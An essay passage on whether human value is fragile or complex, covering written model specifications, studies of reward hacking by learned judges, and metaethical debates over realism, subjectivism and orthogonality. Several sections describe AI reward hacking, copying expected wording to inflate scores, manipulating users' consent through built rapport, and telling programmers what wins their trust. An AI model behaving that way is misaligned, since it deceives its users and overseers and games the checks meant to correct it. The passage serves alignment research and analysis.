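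The two problems remain connected, because a shorter description leaves less to install. One participant suggested that a program could now include an instruction to call a language model and ask it what is good, which takes very few bits. Another answered that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up is just as short. Defenders replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the system making the decision and share all its information.

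A further objection is that every goal becomes easier to specify as a model's knowledge grows, including harmful ones. If training tends to produce the simplest goal that fits the data, "what people value" has to be simpler than rivals such as "whatever earns a high rating". Some participants questioned the distinction between prediction and preference, and asked what evidence could show that a model only predicts helpful answers without in any sense preferring to give them.

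Even if motives are not a problem, Barnett's evidence covers only cases that ordinary people can judge, and his standard is the judgement of an average person. A function could meet that standard and still give its highest score to a world that nobody has considered.

### Complex in the abstract, simple to a reader

The number of words needed to pick out V depends on what the listener already knows. *Hamlet* takes up well over 100,000 bytes, but a single word identifies it to a system trained on the play. Arbital's 1,000 bytes might shrink in the same way. If V were one of a million concepts that a model had already formed, the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions would be enough to select it.

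Soares accepts that value could be complex relative to a standard programming language but simple relative to everything an AI has observed. In that case, he says, value would still have been complex all along, but its complexity would not have been a great obstacle.

He doesn't expect this to happen. He thinks language models have so far provided little evidence that the concepts they have picked up are compact or correct. He gives the example of monkeys, which have no concept of genetic fitness even though evolution selected them for it. Someone replied that monkeys can't reason about genes, while a system that understands human writing must understand the concepts it expresses.

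Soares also says that his argument relies more on fragility than on complexity. He thinks that many concepts lie close to the right one, and that getting almost the right concept doesn't lead to almost as good a result. A short S is easier to write down, but small errors in it can still matter. With a 20-bit selection, for example, one wrong bit might pick out "what people say they value" instead of "what people value".

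### Do written specifications settle conflicts?

AI companies now write specifications in ordinary language and rely on trained models to interpret them. OpenAI, for example, publishes a long document called the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and helps guide their training.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for questions that such documents fail to settle. They began with a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs from it and had language models write requests that brought the two values in each pair into conflict. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs.

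Twelve models from four companies answered more than 300,000 of these requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. On more than 70,000 requests, the answers diverged substantially across most of the models.

Zhang and colleagues then had three language models judge whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. All five answers failed for 1.1% of 1,000 randomly chosen requests, and for 5.1% of 1,000 requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. If five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them. Each pair of judges reached the same verdict only 68% to 77% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues found that most of these disagreements came from different readings of the document rather than carelessness.

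They also found gaps in S. When a user in a dangerous situation asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm. Some offered other safety advice and others only refused, but the judges rated all the answers as equally compliant. Here S leaves out something important, namely what makes one safe answer better than another.

The researchers designed every request to create a conflict, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary users run into such problems. They also don't measure how steep V is, because the scores record which value an answer favours, and two answers could be far apart on that scale but almost equally good.

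Disagreement between models is also indirect evidence about a document. Models may disagree because they were trained differently, and a contradiction produces no disagreement if they all resolve it the same way. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) examined the text itself. They divided the August 2026 version of the Model Spec into 405 rules and grouped the related ones. They then used a language model to search for situations in which two rules of equal rank applied, no answer could satisfy both, and nothing else in the document resolved the conflict.

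The search produced 13 candidates, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them. In one, a developer wants a program to receive only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". One rule forbids adding comments, but another requires the model to point out false premises. In another, a user asks for a fictional monologue in favour of slavery. The model should state clearly that slavery is wrong, but also help with creative work without imposing a point of view.

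Five conflicts are very few among the roughly 82,000 possible pairs of rules, although the search didn't compare rules of different rank. When Xie and colleagues stopped requiring a full demonstration of each conflict, the language model reported 221, of which only three were real. Most of the others turned out not to be conflicts once the reviewers considered the document's exceptions and examples. This supports Grace's side, because a long description with plenty of examples can be much more coherent than it seems from two sentences read in isolation.

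But the method can find conflicts only between things the document mentions. If its writers had forgotten something as important as boredom, the document would have no rule about it that could conflict with another. In the five confirmed cases, S includes both considerations but doesn't rank them. The study doesn't estimate how much worse the world becomes when a model chooses wrongly between them, and an unflagged mistake about Canberra would usually do little harm.

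### Learned judges under pressure

Conflicting instructions test S on one answer at a time. Training and search test it harder, because they favour whatever scores highest. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a pattern in which the score keeps rising while real quality levels off and then declines. Researchers have found this pattern across several training methods and in systems that select the highest-scoring of many answers.

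This decline isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a learned reward that is always too high by the same amount still ranks every answer correctly. The harm comes from errors that favour the behaviour that optimisation selects for. The paper cites an experiment by Wahi in which changing a prompt raised a score for the quality of a model's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had merely copied the expected wording and was no more precise at identifying defects.

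The design of the reward model also matters. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three learned reward models by having each pick the best of up to 405 answers that small language models generated for each of 1,000 prompts. The standard reward model gave its own choices the highest scores, but a separate model that stood in for human preferences rated those choices lowest and rated the choices of the paper's proposed design highest.

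Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, followed the decline during training. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to answer medical questions, using a rubric for each question, which is a list of criteria with weights. A cheap language model judged which criteria an answer met, and the reward was

R = (w₁s₁ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ),

where each w is a weight and each s is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Every 20 training steps, Yang and colleagues also tested the model on 1,000 difficult questions from another source. The cheap judge and a stronger judge, which played no part in the training, both graded those answers.

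Both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell to an average of 28.2% between steps 400 and 600, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. In a second experiment, on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

The judges applied the same criteria, so missing criteria can't explain why their scores diverged. The weaker judge gave credit for criteria that the stronger judge marked as unmet. For instance, an answer that opens with bullet points can earn credit for being well organised whatever it contains.

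As a remedy, Yang and colleagues tested ignoring a random selection of the criteria, about 30% or 50% of them, at each training step. Dropping half raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical ones. Because the missing half keeps changing, the model has to attend to all of the criteria and can't rely on the same trick at every step. If the same half were always missing, the model would probably neglect it. The best scores at any point in training were about the same with or without this method, so stopping early would have prevented most of the damage, provided someone had a better judge to show when to stop.

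Yang and colleagues don't assume that the stronger judge measures quality perfectly. They argue that a fixed bias in it could not make its score fall while the other score rose, though they can't rule out errors that change as the answers change. The stronger judge is therefore another S, and its scoring formula determines in advance how steeply its scores can fall. With 20 equally weighted criteria, an answer that fails one always loses 5%. If the formula multiplied the criteria instead of adding them, the same answer would score zero.

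## The argument that fragile value presupposes subjectivism

So far V has meant the true ranking of outcomes, whatever makes that ranking true. Some critics doubt that someone who believes value is fragile can stay neutral about what makes it true. They reason that if a future is worthless because human values did not shape it, then human attitudes must be what gives things worth. Łukasz Stafiniak and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, come closest to making this argument in *Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value* (2026), where they write that Yudkowsky's thesis "depends on metaethical anti-realism".

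Carlsmith also says, in an essay on C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, that Yudkowsky's version of the discussion about AI alignment "rests centrally on such anti-realism". But that describes an outlook, and people often hold an outlook that their conclusions don't require. Anti-realism is also broader than subjectivism, since it includes error theory and expressivism. Neither text sets out an argument from fragility to subjectivism step by step, so the following is a reconstruction, made as strong as possible.

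1. Almost every future that human values do not shape is worth next to nothing, while some futures that they do shape are worth a great deal.
2. Human values must therefore match the true standard of worth far better than the values of most other possible minds do.
3. If the standard is independent of human attitudes, this match has no good explanation. Perhaps capable minds in general can discover the standard, but then many non-human futures would be good. Otherwise humans found it by luck, and nobody should believe in that much luck.
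4. If human attitudes set the standard, the match needs no luck.
5. So anyone who accepts the first premise should conclude that human attitudes set the standard, which is a form of subjectivism.

"Presupposes" is too strong, because a lucky match is improbable but not impossible. The argument can establish at most that subjectivism best explains the first premise. Even that would be awkward for many philosophers. In a survey that the philosopher Toby Ord cited to readers of the forum LessWrong, 56.3% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 27.7% towards anti-realism. The early 2010 thread *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions* opens with Ord's figures.

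### Three things called "human values"

A shorter version of the argument goes straight from the premise that futures without human values are worthless to the conclusion that human valuing must create worth. It sounds convincing because "human values" can mean several things, and *Value is Fragile* uses the phrase for all of them. When Yudkowsky says that a universe of paperclips would not be beautiful "by the standards of human value", he means a standard for judging worlds. When he says that even cosmopolitan values are "represented in your brain", he means something that neurons store. When he imagines a mind that contains most of a "specification of human value" but lacks boredom, he means a description, S, inside another agent.

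If "human values" means the standard, an objective V can be as steep as a subjective one. For example, a world might be worth nothing unless conscious beings in it keep learning new things, and this might be as independent of human opinion as the fact that 7 is prime.

Subjectivism also does not make V steep. If people turned out, on reflection, to be easygoing liberals, a subjectivist should conclude that a huge variety of futures are excellent.

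Now suppose "human values" means what brains store or what programmers give to a machine. Values in this sense could be like the only chart of the safe channel through a reef. If the crew loses the chart, the ship will probably run aground, and a copy with one wrong number may be just as dangerous, but neither fact implies that the chart created the reef. Similarly, human brains could hold the only detailed information about V in this part of the universe without determining what V is.

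Much of the 2009 essay fits this reading. Yudkowsky writes that valuable things appear because a goal system that values them acts to create them. A realist can agree, since friendships don't come about just because friendship is good. Somebody has to want them and bring them about. If everyone who wants them disappears, friendships may disappear too, but friendship would still be just as good.

Lewis, for example, was a realist who feared that one generation might fail to pass on its values to the next. As Carlsmith recounts, he believed in an objective moral law, which he called the *Tao*, and thought that cultures around the world had recognised it. But he also thought that people grasp it only after their elders have trained their habits and emotions from an early age. He feared that a generation that had stopped believing in the *Tao* would gain the power to decide the values of all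 later generations. Lewis did not hold Yudkowsky's thesis, since he made no claim about aliens or paperclips, but his realism led him to think that humanity could lose its grasp of what matters through a failure of inheritance.

### Does fragility need anti-realism at all?

"Strong moral realism", as the 2010 thread defines it, really would conflict with the inheritance claim. It holds that all or almost all beings, given enough computing power and an accurate picture of the world, would agree on how the universe should be and help to make it so. If that were true, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would give up paperclips, and nobody would need to pass human values on. The opening post adds that most philosophers who call themselves realists mean something much weaker.

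This difference is a problem for Stafiniak and Claude's own explanation of the link. They argue that if no objective structure constrains the values a mind can have, then the space of possible goals is vast and mostly worthless. But a fact about what is good need not constrain what anyone wants. People can want to smoke while knowing that it is harmful. Realism would shrink the space of possible goals only if capable minds also find moral truth and follow it, a premise realists can accept or reject.

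They also pose a dilemma, arguing that the fragility thesis fails whether or not human values would converge if everyone had full information and reflected well. People have started from very different values, including Aztec priests who tortured children because they thought the tears would please the rain god, and modern Scandinavian social democrats. If reflection would bring all of them to similar values, those values must be easy to reach, so value isn't fragile. If human values would not converge, there is no single target called "human values" for an AI to miss, and the thesis makes no sense.

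The case for convergence concerns how many starting points would lead people to V, but that number is no guide to how much worth a future loses when it departs from the best one. The starting points are also all human. Stafiniak and Claude cite shard theory, an account of how learning forms values, whose founders point out that millions of times a day, human development produces people who care about one another, despite great differences in culture and experience. Those people all have human brains, so values that nearly every human would reach could still be very rare among possible minds.

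If human values don't converge, fragility still makes sense as Carlsmith's relation between two agents, which needs no shared target. Stafiniak and Claude reasonably say that nobody can be slightly off from a cloud of different ideals, but something can lie well outside the cloud, as a universe of paperclips probably does.

They do not conclude that AI is safe. They worry that a powerful system could make a stable and monstrous set of values permanent, as if the Aztec priesthood had gained control of the future. The agent would still be acting on an S that leaves out most of what matters, although this danger doesn't depend on small errors.

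Ord suggested a looser connection, which survives these objections better. He thinks anti-realism fits well with complex value and realism with simple value. If value comes from human psychology, it can be just as untidy. If it is a fundamental feature of reality, Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses, favours a simple account of it. Yudkowsky replied in the thread that the razor applies to hypotheses about what causes physical events. He argued that people may find short axioms more elegant in mathematics but have no similar reason to think them more likely to be true, and that moral truths are more like mathematical ones.

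Even if Ord is right, a simple V can still be steep, like the narrow band, and people can still describe it badly. A realist might reasonably expect fewer basic goods than a subjectivist does, and so consider specification fragility somewhat less likely, but would not have to reject it.

### What Yudkowsky means by "right"

Yudkowsky's own metaethics, which he set out in *The Meaning of Right* (2008), is hard to classify because he thinks moral truth doesn't change when people's attitudes change, but also that it has no source outside humanity.

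Yudkowsky begins with planning. If someone ought to save a child on a railway track, they ought to flip the switch that stops the train, and therefore to pull the string that flips the switch and press the button that pulls the string. Rightness passes backwards from results to the actions that lead to them. A simple machine for saving children could plan the same way by attaching a label to every event that leads to the child's survival. The label would stand for that one property. In a human, he thinks, "right" stands for an enormous computation that takes into account whether everyone survived, whether they are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else. It also includes the arguments that would change the person's mind. Nobody can write it all down, just as nobody can list the neurons in their own brain.

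Yudkowsky distinguishes two ways of using a word such as "sexy". It can take two inputs, the person judged and the admirer who judges, so that the answer varies with the admirer. It can also name one admirer's sense of what is sexy, in which case the only input is the person judged. He uses "right" in the second way. For him, whether an act is right depends on a fixed set of values, which he assumes his listeners largely share, and not on the values of whoever is asking.

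He illustrates the difference with a pill that would make him want to kill people. If someone slipped it to him, he might well kill people, but it would still be wrong, because "right" would still refer to h and not to his new values. He also argues that brains compute rightness but do not control it, and compares it to a fact of arithmetic. Seventeen objects leave a remainder of 2 when divided into fives, and this is a fact about the objects even though none of them is labeled with it.

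People can also be wrong about it. Someone who thought it right to enslave defeated enemies was mistaken, because h covers what people would conclude after hearing all the arguments, which their present opinions only approximate.

At the same time, Yudkowsky says he can't offer a source of morality beyond humanity, and he doubts that one would help. If a great light in the sky announced that pain was better than happiness, people would still have to decide whether to obey. In another essay, *Could Anything Be Right?*, he asks readers to imagine a morality that no human could see any reason to adopt. He wonders what would make it a morality rather than an order to murder carved on a stone tablet.

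Ord asked whether the theory came down to saying that "I should X" means "I would attempt to X were I fully informed". Yudkowsky thought this missed the point, and replied in *Morality as Fixed Computation* with the example of an AI that runs on the principle "Do what I want." This principle refers to whatever the person wants at the time. If a programmer wants something difficult, such as a cure for every disease, the AI could instead alter the programmer to want something easy and then supply it. Judged by a fixed standard, the alteration would be a disaster even if it left the programmer pleased.

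### Why critics still call it relativism

In the 2010 thread, Yudkowsky calls himself a moral cognitivist, meaning he thinks moral claims are true or false, and denies that he is a relativist. Much of the argument concerns the Babyeaters, aliens from his fiction who think it right to eat their own children. One critic asks why humans should act on human preferences rather than Babyeater ones, and proposes the answer "because that's what we prefer". Yudkowsky rejects this and answers that children should live and be happy and have fun, pointing out that his answer doesn't mention humans. In his view, human brains explain why people find the answer compelling but are not part of its justification.

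One critic understood that the pill wouldn't change what was right, but objected to how Yudkowsky chose h. Of the countless possible computations, "right" refers to a very specific one, and the critic argued that it stands out only because someone looked at human brains and liked what they found there. A critic added that engineers could program an AI with a morality that never refers to humans, but they would still have consulted their own brains to decide what to program.

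Another objection is that the theory rules out moral disagreement. Yudkowsky says that humans and Babyeaters do not disagree about morality, because the Babyeater word that translators render as "morality" is about something else. A participant applied the same reasoning to the English and the Spanish, and then to opponents of abolitionism, who could say that abolitionists were not wrong about morality but were merely discussing "abolitionism". Yudkowsky's partial answer is that human brains are similar enough that most human quarrels are about what everyone would conclude after hearing every argument. But he admits that a psychopath who wants a whole pie may never agree that fairness means equal shares.

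The two sides are partly answering different questions. From 1889 to 1960, a metal bar kept near Paris determined which length the word "metre" named. If the bar had been longer, Mount Everest would have been just as tall, but its height in metres would have been a smaller number. Yudkowsky is right that, on his theory, changing human attitudes would not change what is good, just as a longer bar would not have changed the mountain. His critics are also right that human attitudes determine which standard the word "good" refers to, as the bar did for "metre". Whether the theory counts as subjectivism depends on whether the label requires what is good to depend on human attitudes, or only what the word "good" refers to.

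The difference affects the argument's first premise. If "good" takes two inputs, a paperclip universe is worthless by human standards but superb by the standards of the machine that made it, and nobody can call it worthless without saying by whose standards. To call non-human futures worthless without qualification, a subjectivist has to fix one standard and apply it to every future, as Yudkowsky does. Fixing the standard lets him readily explain why human values come close to it, but does not further support the claim that V is steep.

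### Why humans in particular?

The analogy of the reef chart does not explain how the chart came to be accurate, and here the argument for subjectivism has real force. Yudkowsky concludes that people must not relax their grip on the future, which follows only if futures with human inheritance tend to be better than those without it. His thesis sentence does not establish this, because it could be true even if both kinds of future were equally bad.

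Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely goal systems, and only ten of them would lead to a good future. If human values are no better than a random choice, the chance of a good future is 1% with humans in charge and about 1% without them. Passing on human values would then gain nothing, even if V were extremely steep and good futures extremely rare. Anyone making the inheritance claim needs a reason to think that humans are much more likely than chance to have one of the ten.

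Subjectivism gives a reason to think human values are close to the correct ones, since human attitudes set the standard. On the idealised version, people may still be some way from the standard, because it depends on the attitudes they would have after reflection. Slave owners' actual attitudes, for example, could differ greatly from those, but the reflection would still start from their own attitudes. A realist has to explain why humans, as evolved apes, came close to a truth that doesn't depend on their opinions, and also why most other minds would not.

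### Street's evolutionary argument

The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that realists cannot explain the match. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) introduces arguments of this type with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. In the example, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, and one species of baobab is in fact native to Australia. But you no longer have any reason to hold the belief, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true.

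Street thinks natural selection resembles the pill. It significantly shaped human values, and there is no reason to suppose that knowing moral truths helped our ancestors reproduce, so human values are extremely unlikely to track those truths. For instance, parents who love their children tend to leave more descendants, and would do so even if love were worthless. Joyce similarly argues that people evolved a capacity for moral judgement because it helped them cooperate, an explanation that doesn't require any of the judgements to be true.

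Dale and Saad report that Street uses the argument to support constructivism, not to conclude that nothing is good. According to constructivism, moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would yield when applied to people's actual moral attitudes. Dale and Saad compare this with etiquette. Nobody worries that evolution misled us about the true rules of etiquette, because our attitudes determine the rules, and different attitudes would have produced different rules. If morality works similarly, the match between human values and moral truth is no coincidence.

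This supports the third premise, that realists have no good explanation of the match, but it is not evidence against axiological fragility. A realist who found Street convincing could still believe that V is steep. The outlook would be grimmer, because human-shaped futures would probably be worthless too, and people could not tell which futures had value.

### Realist replies

Several philosophers, including Guy Kahane and Selim Berker, have argued that debunking proves too much. Evolution also shaped the faculties people use for mathematics and logic, so a careless debunker may end up doubting arithmetic. In an exchange under the essay *Morality isn't objective*, one answer is that spotting contradictions helps a creature survive in a way that spotting moral facts does not. The exchange also includes a demand, which seems fair to both sides, that the debunker give a reason to think the source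 of a belief is unreliable and not just name the source.

Carlsmith's best guess is that realism is false, and he considers the lack of access to moral facts the strongest objection to it. But he notes that a similar puzzle arises for mathematics and consciousness. Nobody has a settled account of how people know about numbers either, and he thinks the case against moral knowledge might look weaker once there is one.

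A realist can also refuse to give up the beliefs. *Two Dogmas of LessWrong*, an essay by a moral realist, equates doubting moral truth with doubting that the external world exists. Someone may be more certain that it is wrong to torture infants for fun than of any premise about natural selection. Dale and Saad accept that it can be reasonable to reject an argument that threatens a very large share of what people believe. This reply entitles people to keep their convictions, but it doesn't explain how those convictions came to be right. It also works best for convictions about cruelty, since far fewer people are as certain that a universe of repeated bliss would be worthless.

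Human values might instead be roughly right. Dale and Saad distinguish arguments that our morality is deeply mistaken from arguments that it is merely parochial, meaning that its categories only approximate the moral truth. If it is merely parochial, an AI with our values might be somewhat off target but stay within tolerable bounds. But the shape of V determines what is tolerable, which is a problem for those who believe value is fragile. If V resembles the product of ten goods, and evolution left humans blind to one of them because it never affected how many children anyone had, being right about the other nine might not be enough.

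Other realists think evolutionary explanations discredit some values but not others. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that they undermine egoistic values but not impartial concern for everyone's good. Other philosophers have made such arguments against the desire for retribution and the tendency to favour one's own species. This selective approach weakens some of the evidence for fragility. A realist could use Yudkowsky's account of how boredom evolved to doubt that endless repetition is bad. Realists who rely on intuitions about boredom would have to answer this objection, but Yudkowsky would not, because on his theory the origin of a value doesn't count against it.

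Some realists look for a common cause that would link human values to what is good. If survival, health and cooperation really are good, selection will tend to produce creatures that value good things, even though goodness as such has no effect on selection. This would explain why humans are nearer the truth about value than a paperclip maximiser, which selection did not shape. But the explanation relies on the judgements that survival and cooperation are good, which are among those Street calls into question. Selection has also favoured less admirable tendencies, such as hostility to strangers.

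Stafiniak and Claude try to avoid relying on luck. They take moral facts to be facts about what it is to have a perspective among others who have their own. A being with a perspective can discover these facts by reflecting on its situation, much as it discovers mathematical truths. They do not expect every powerful machine to discover them, since a machine that merely optimises may have no perspective to reflect on. They would still need to explain why understanding other perspectives gives a being reason to care about them, since a skilled torturer may understand a victim very well.

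A reply of this kind also removes support for the inheritance claim if reason alone reveals what is good, because any sufficiently rational mind, human or not, could then find it. To keep the claim, a realist needs a source of moral knowledge that humans have and most possible minds lack. Feeling is one candidate. If a creature learns that pain is bad by being in pain, a machine that feels nothing may never learn it. But a conscious alien or a conscious machine could, and either might build a good future without inheriting anything from us.

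## What realists and anti-realists must each accept

The inheritance claim fits subjectivism better than realism, because a realist has to explain why humans in particular have the right values. The two fragility claims don't require that explanation and are compatible with almost any metaethics. The choice of metaethics does affect what a steep V would consist in, what a specification would have to describe, and how anyone could check it.

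*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) describes an AI assistant that must get a user's consent before doing anything consequential. During training, consent means explicit approval. After its release, the assistant learns to build emotional rapport, because trusting users are easier to help, and people start approving things they would never otherwise have approved. The assistant has still met S exactly as written. Whether anything of value has been lost depends on how much consent matters when it comes from rapport the assistant built.

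Robust realism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term, makes moral facts objective, so for a robust realist every user and developer could get the answer to this question wrong. For a simple subjectivist, the answer depends on the speaker's present attitudes. A user who has grown fond of the assistant may approve of the arrangement, so by her standard nothing is missing, while a critic who finds it sinister can truthfully say that something is. For an idealised subjectivist, the answer depends on what the user would think if she knew how the assistant had won her trust.

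An expressivist thinks that a critic who calls such consent worthless is voicing an attitude rather than reporting a fact. Many expressivists can still talk about V, the true ranking of outcomes, because they hold that calling a moral claim true is just a way of making the claim again. When they say that V is steep, they express a strong preference for the best outcomes over nearby ones. An error theorist thinks that nothing is valuable, so nothing of value can be lost, though she may still hate it when machines manipulate her.

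| View | What would make V steep | What S would have to capture | How people could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust realism | Facts about goodness, whatever anyone thinks | Those facts | Moral argument and intuition, if these track the facts |
| Simple subjectivism | The speaker's present attitudes | Those attitudes, including ones the speaker can't put into words | Questions, observation and introspection |
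| Idealised subjectivism | The attitudes people would have after learning more and reflecting | The result of that reflection, or a procedure that leads to it | Some reflection now, and predictions about the rest |
| Expressivism | The attitudes a speaker voices and stands by in calling outcomes good or bad | The ranking that expresses those attitudes | Moral argument, which can change the attitudes as well as reveal them |
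| Error theory | Nothing, because there is no V | What people want | Psychology |

Deciding whether V is steep requires a premise from first-order ethics, such as the claim that manipulated consent is worth almost nothing. Realists and subjectivists can each accept or reject that claim, so knowing which of the first four views is correct wouldn't settle the question. A hedonist, whether realist or subjectivist, would reject it, since the users in Spizzirri's case may be perfectly happy.

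Simple subjectivism comes closest to settling by itself whether value is fragile. Most people have no present attitude towards most possible worlds, and where they have none, V is undefined, so it is neither steep nor gentle. But how far people's attitudes extend is a question for psychology. A realist, meanwhile, need not believe in a single V for everybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who thinks that different values and duties apply to different castes, and that this is just how the universe is.

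Realists and anti-realists both face the problem of incomparable outcomes, which the gamble scale can't handle. Spizzirri draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. If Berlin was right, V can be steep only between outcomes that people can rank, and any S that put exact weights on liberty and mercy would misdescribe V.

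Error theory rules out axiological fragility, but only because it rules out every claim about how good outcomes are. An error theorist denies both that V is steep and that it is gentle. She can say that she doesn't want a universe of paperclips, but not that it would be worse than ours.

### A target is enough

An anti-realist faces specification fragility as long as she wants something. Suppose she runs a care home and asks an AI to manage it. She wants the residents to have safety, company and privacy, but her instructions mention only safety. The AI installs cameras in every bedroom and turns visitors away because they might bring infections. She thinks no moral fact condemns this, but she has still lost most of what she wanted. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted goods applies in the same way, because it is about a person's utility, whether or not that utility is correct.

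The claim therefore requires only a target and imperfect access to it. Arbital uses "value" as a neutral placeholder for whatever the speaker ultimately wants, or ought to want, from the future. This can be what people would agree on after full reflection, a list of goods such as Frankena's, or the preferences of someone who thinks talk of rightness is confused but still prefers some futures to others.

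Whichever target they choose, developers have to convey it to the AI, keep the AI aiming at it as the AI modifies itself, and find ways to recover from mistakes. A simple target would make the first task easier but wouldn't remove the others. For example, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that the only proper goal of any agent is to increase the compression of sensory information. Someone who agreed would still need to build an AI that pursued compression and kept doing so as it modified itself.

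Arbital concedes that nobody can conclusively establish the complexity of value without a metaethics. This lets a realist hope that value is simple, which weakens one argument for specification fragility. It doesn't affect the other arguments, because people can describe even a simple target badly.

Metaethics affects how well people can know the target. Spizzirri points out that someone who chooses A over B may be acting on a deep conviction or a whim, conforming to others, misunderstanding the options, or trying to influence what the AI does later. The recorded choice is the same in every case. On simple subjectivism, better psychology could in principle tell these cases apart, because the target is itself an attitude. A realist faces a further gap between what people value and what is valuable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, realism doesn't guarantee access to moral facts, and we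 could all be wrong about facts that don't depend on our minds. So robust realists have, if anything, more reason than subjectivists to distrust a specification based on people's opinions.

Arbital's placeholder cannot cover two views, because both imply that trying to give an AI the right values is a mistake. The first, a view about AI rights, holds that all feasible AIs would have desires of their own, that none could gain enough of an advantage to wipe out humanity, and that a good future is one in which everyone is free to pursue their own values and trade. This view includes a V, much like the easygoing liberal's, but does not need an S.

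The other view, a form of strong moral realism, is that goodness is inherently compelling to all or almost all powerful minds. Arbital calls this moral internalism, but philosophers usually use that term for the narrower view that anyone who sincerely judges something good must have some motivation to pursue it. This narrower view, motivational internalism, does not imply anything about which minds will form such judgements.

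### Would a capable mind find the truth and follow it?

If every powerful mind were moved to act on the moral truths it discovered, realism could remove the practical problem. A capable AI would discover those truths and be guided by V itself, so faults in its original S wouldn't matter. V could still be steep, so the AI might need to know it very accurately, but nobody would have to write it down.

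The online essay *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* defends this route. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. The essay argues that intelligence tends to produce true beliefs, including true moral beliefs if there are moral truths, and that believing something is wrong is a strong motive not to do it. It concludes that superintelligent agents are likely to be moral.

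In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41% towards internalism. Given these figures, anywhere from about 7% to 41% of them could hold both views. If the views were unrelated, the share would be about 27%, but Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, which would make it lower. An argument that relies on both views is therefore more controversial than realism alone, though a survey can't show that either view is false.

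**Discovery.** Some philosophers think that intelligence would bring moral understanding. As Dung reports, Müller and Cannon argue that a system better than humans at every other kind of reasoning should also be better at moral reasoning and able to reconsider whether its goals are sensible. Railton points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence that learning moral values and learning about the rest of the world may depend on each other.

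But moral mistakes may be harder to detect than factual ones. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's remark that "reality hits back" when a wrong belief leads to wrong predictions, whereas nothing comparable corrects a wrong utility function. A realist might answer with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those on Tuesdays. The man makes no false predictions, yet his indifference seems irrational. Perhaps a very intelligent agent would see that its devotion to paperclips was irrational too.

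But the man's preferences needn't contain a contradiction. Reasoning can lead someone from inconsistent values to consistent ones, but many sets of values may be consistent. If nothing distinguishes the true set, a thinker's conclusions will depend on the values it starts with.

*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) describes Pearce's view that pain and pleasure themselves reveal what is valuable. On this view, any advanced AI that could introspect on its own pain and pleasure would discover moral facts. But even an AI that knew its own pain was bad would need a further argument to conclude that anyone else's pain is bad.

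Developers might also struggle to tell whether an AI had made the discovery. Arbital warns that, if value is complex, an AI that seems to produce correct moral answers from nowhere is more likely to have learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it.

In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) proposes that an AI has an ethics of its own only if it can derive moral principles, intend to act on them, and revise them when it finds inconsistencies. Lu treats these as distinct capacities, so an AI could be good at moral reasoning without intending to act on its conclusions.

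Internalism holds that sincere moral judgement always brings some motivation, which seems to rule out an AI that judges killing wrong but is indifferent to it. Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about how knowledge will affect a mind. Internalists usually accept that a professor of moral philosophy could write excellent papers about duty but feel no motivation to do her own. They deny only that she is making sincere moral judgements. They could say the same about a superintelligence that said killing was wrong and then killed everyone, so the truth of internalism wouldn't prevent such a outcome.

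The argument therefore depends on what "moral judgement" means. If it means getting moral questions right, intelligence may be enough to produce it, but an agent could judge correctly without being motivated to act accordingly. If moral judgement includes that motivation by definition, intelligence may not be enough to produce it.

*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* concedes that someone who sees no general connection between moral belief and motivation can reject the argument at this step. One of its defences is that, in a sufficiently rational agent, believing an act is wrong creates a motive against doing it, though other motives could outweigh that motive. This may be true, but a slight reluctance wouldn't stop an AI with an overwhelming desire for paperclips.

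### Armstrong's case for orthogonality

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong sets moral realism aside because he wants to know which goals people could build into a machine. By intelligence he means the ability to achieve goals efficiently. He argues that high intelligence constrains a machine's final goals extremely little, except by ruling out goals that are too complex to use or that refer to the machine's own intelligence.

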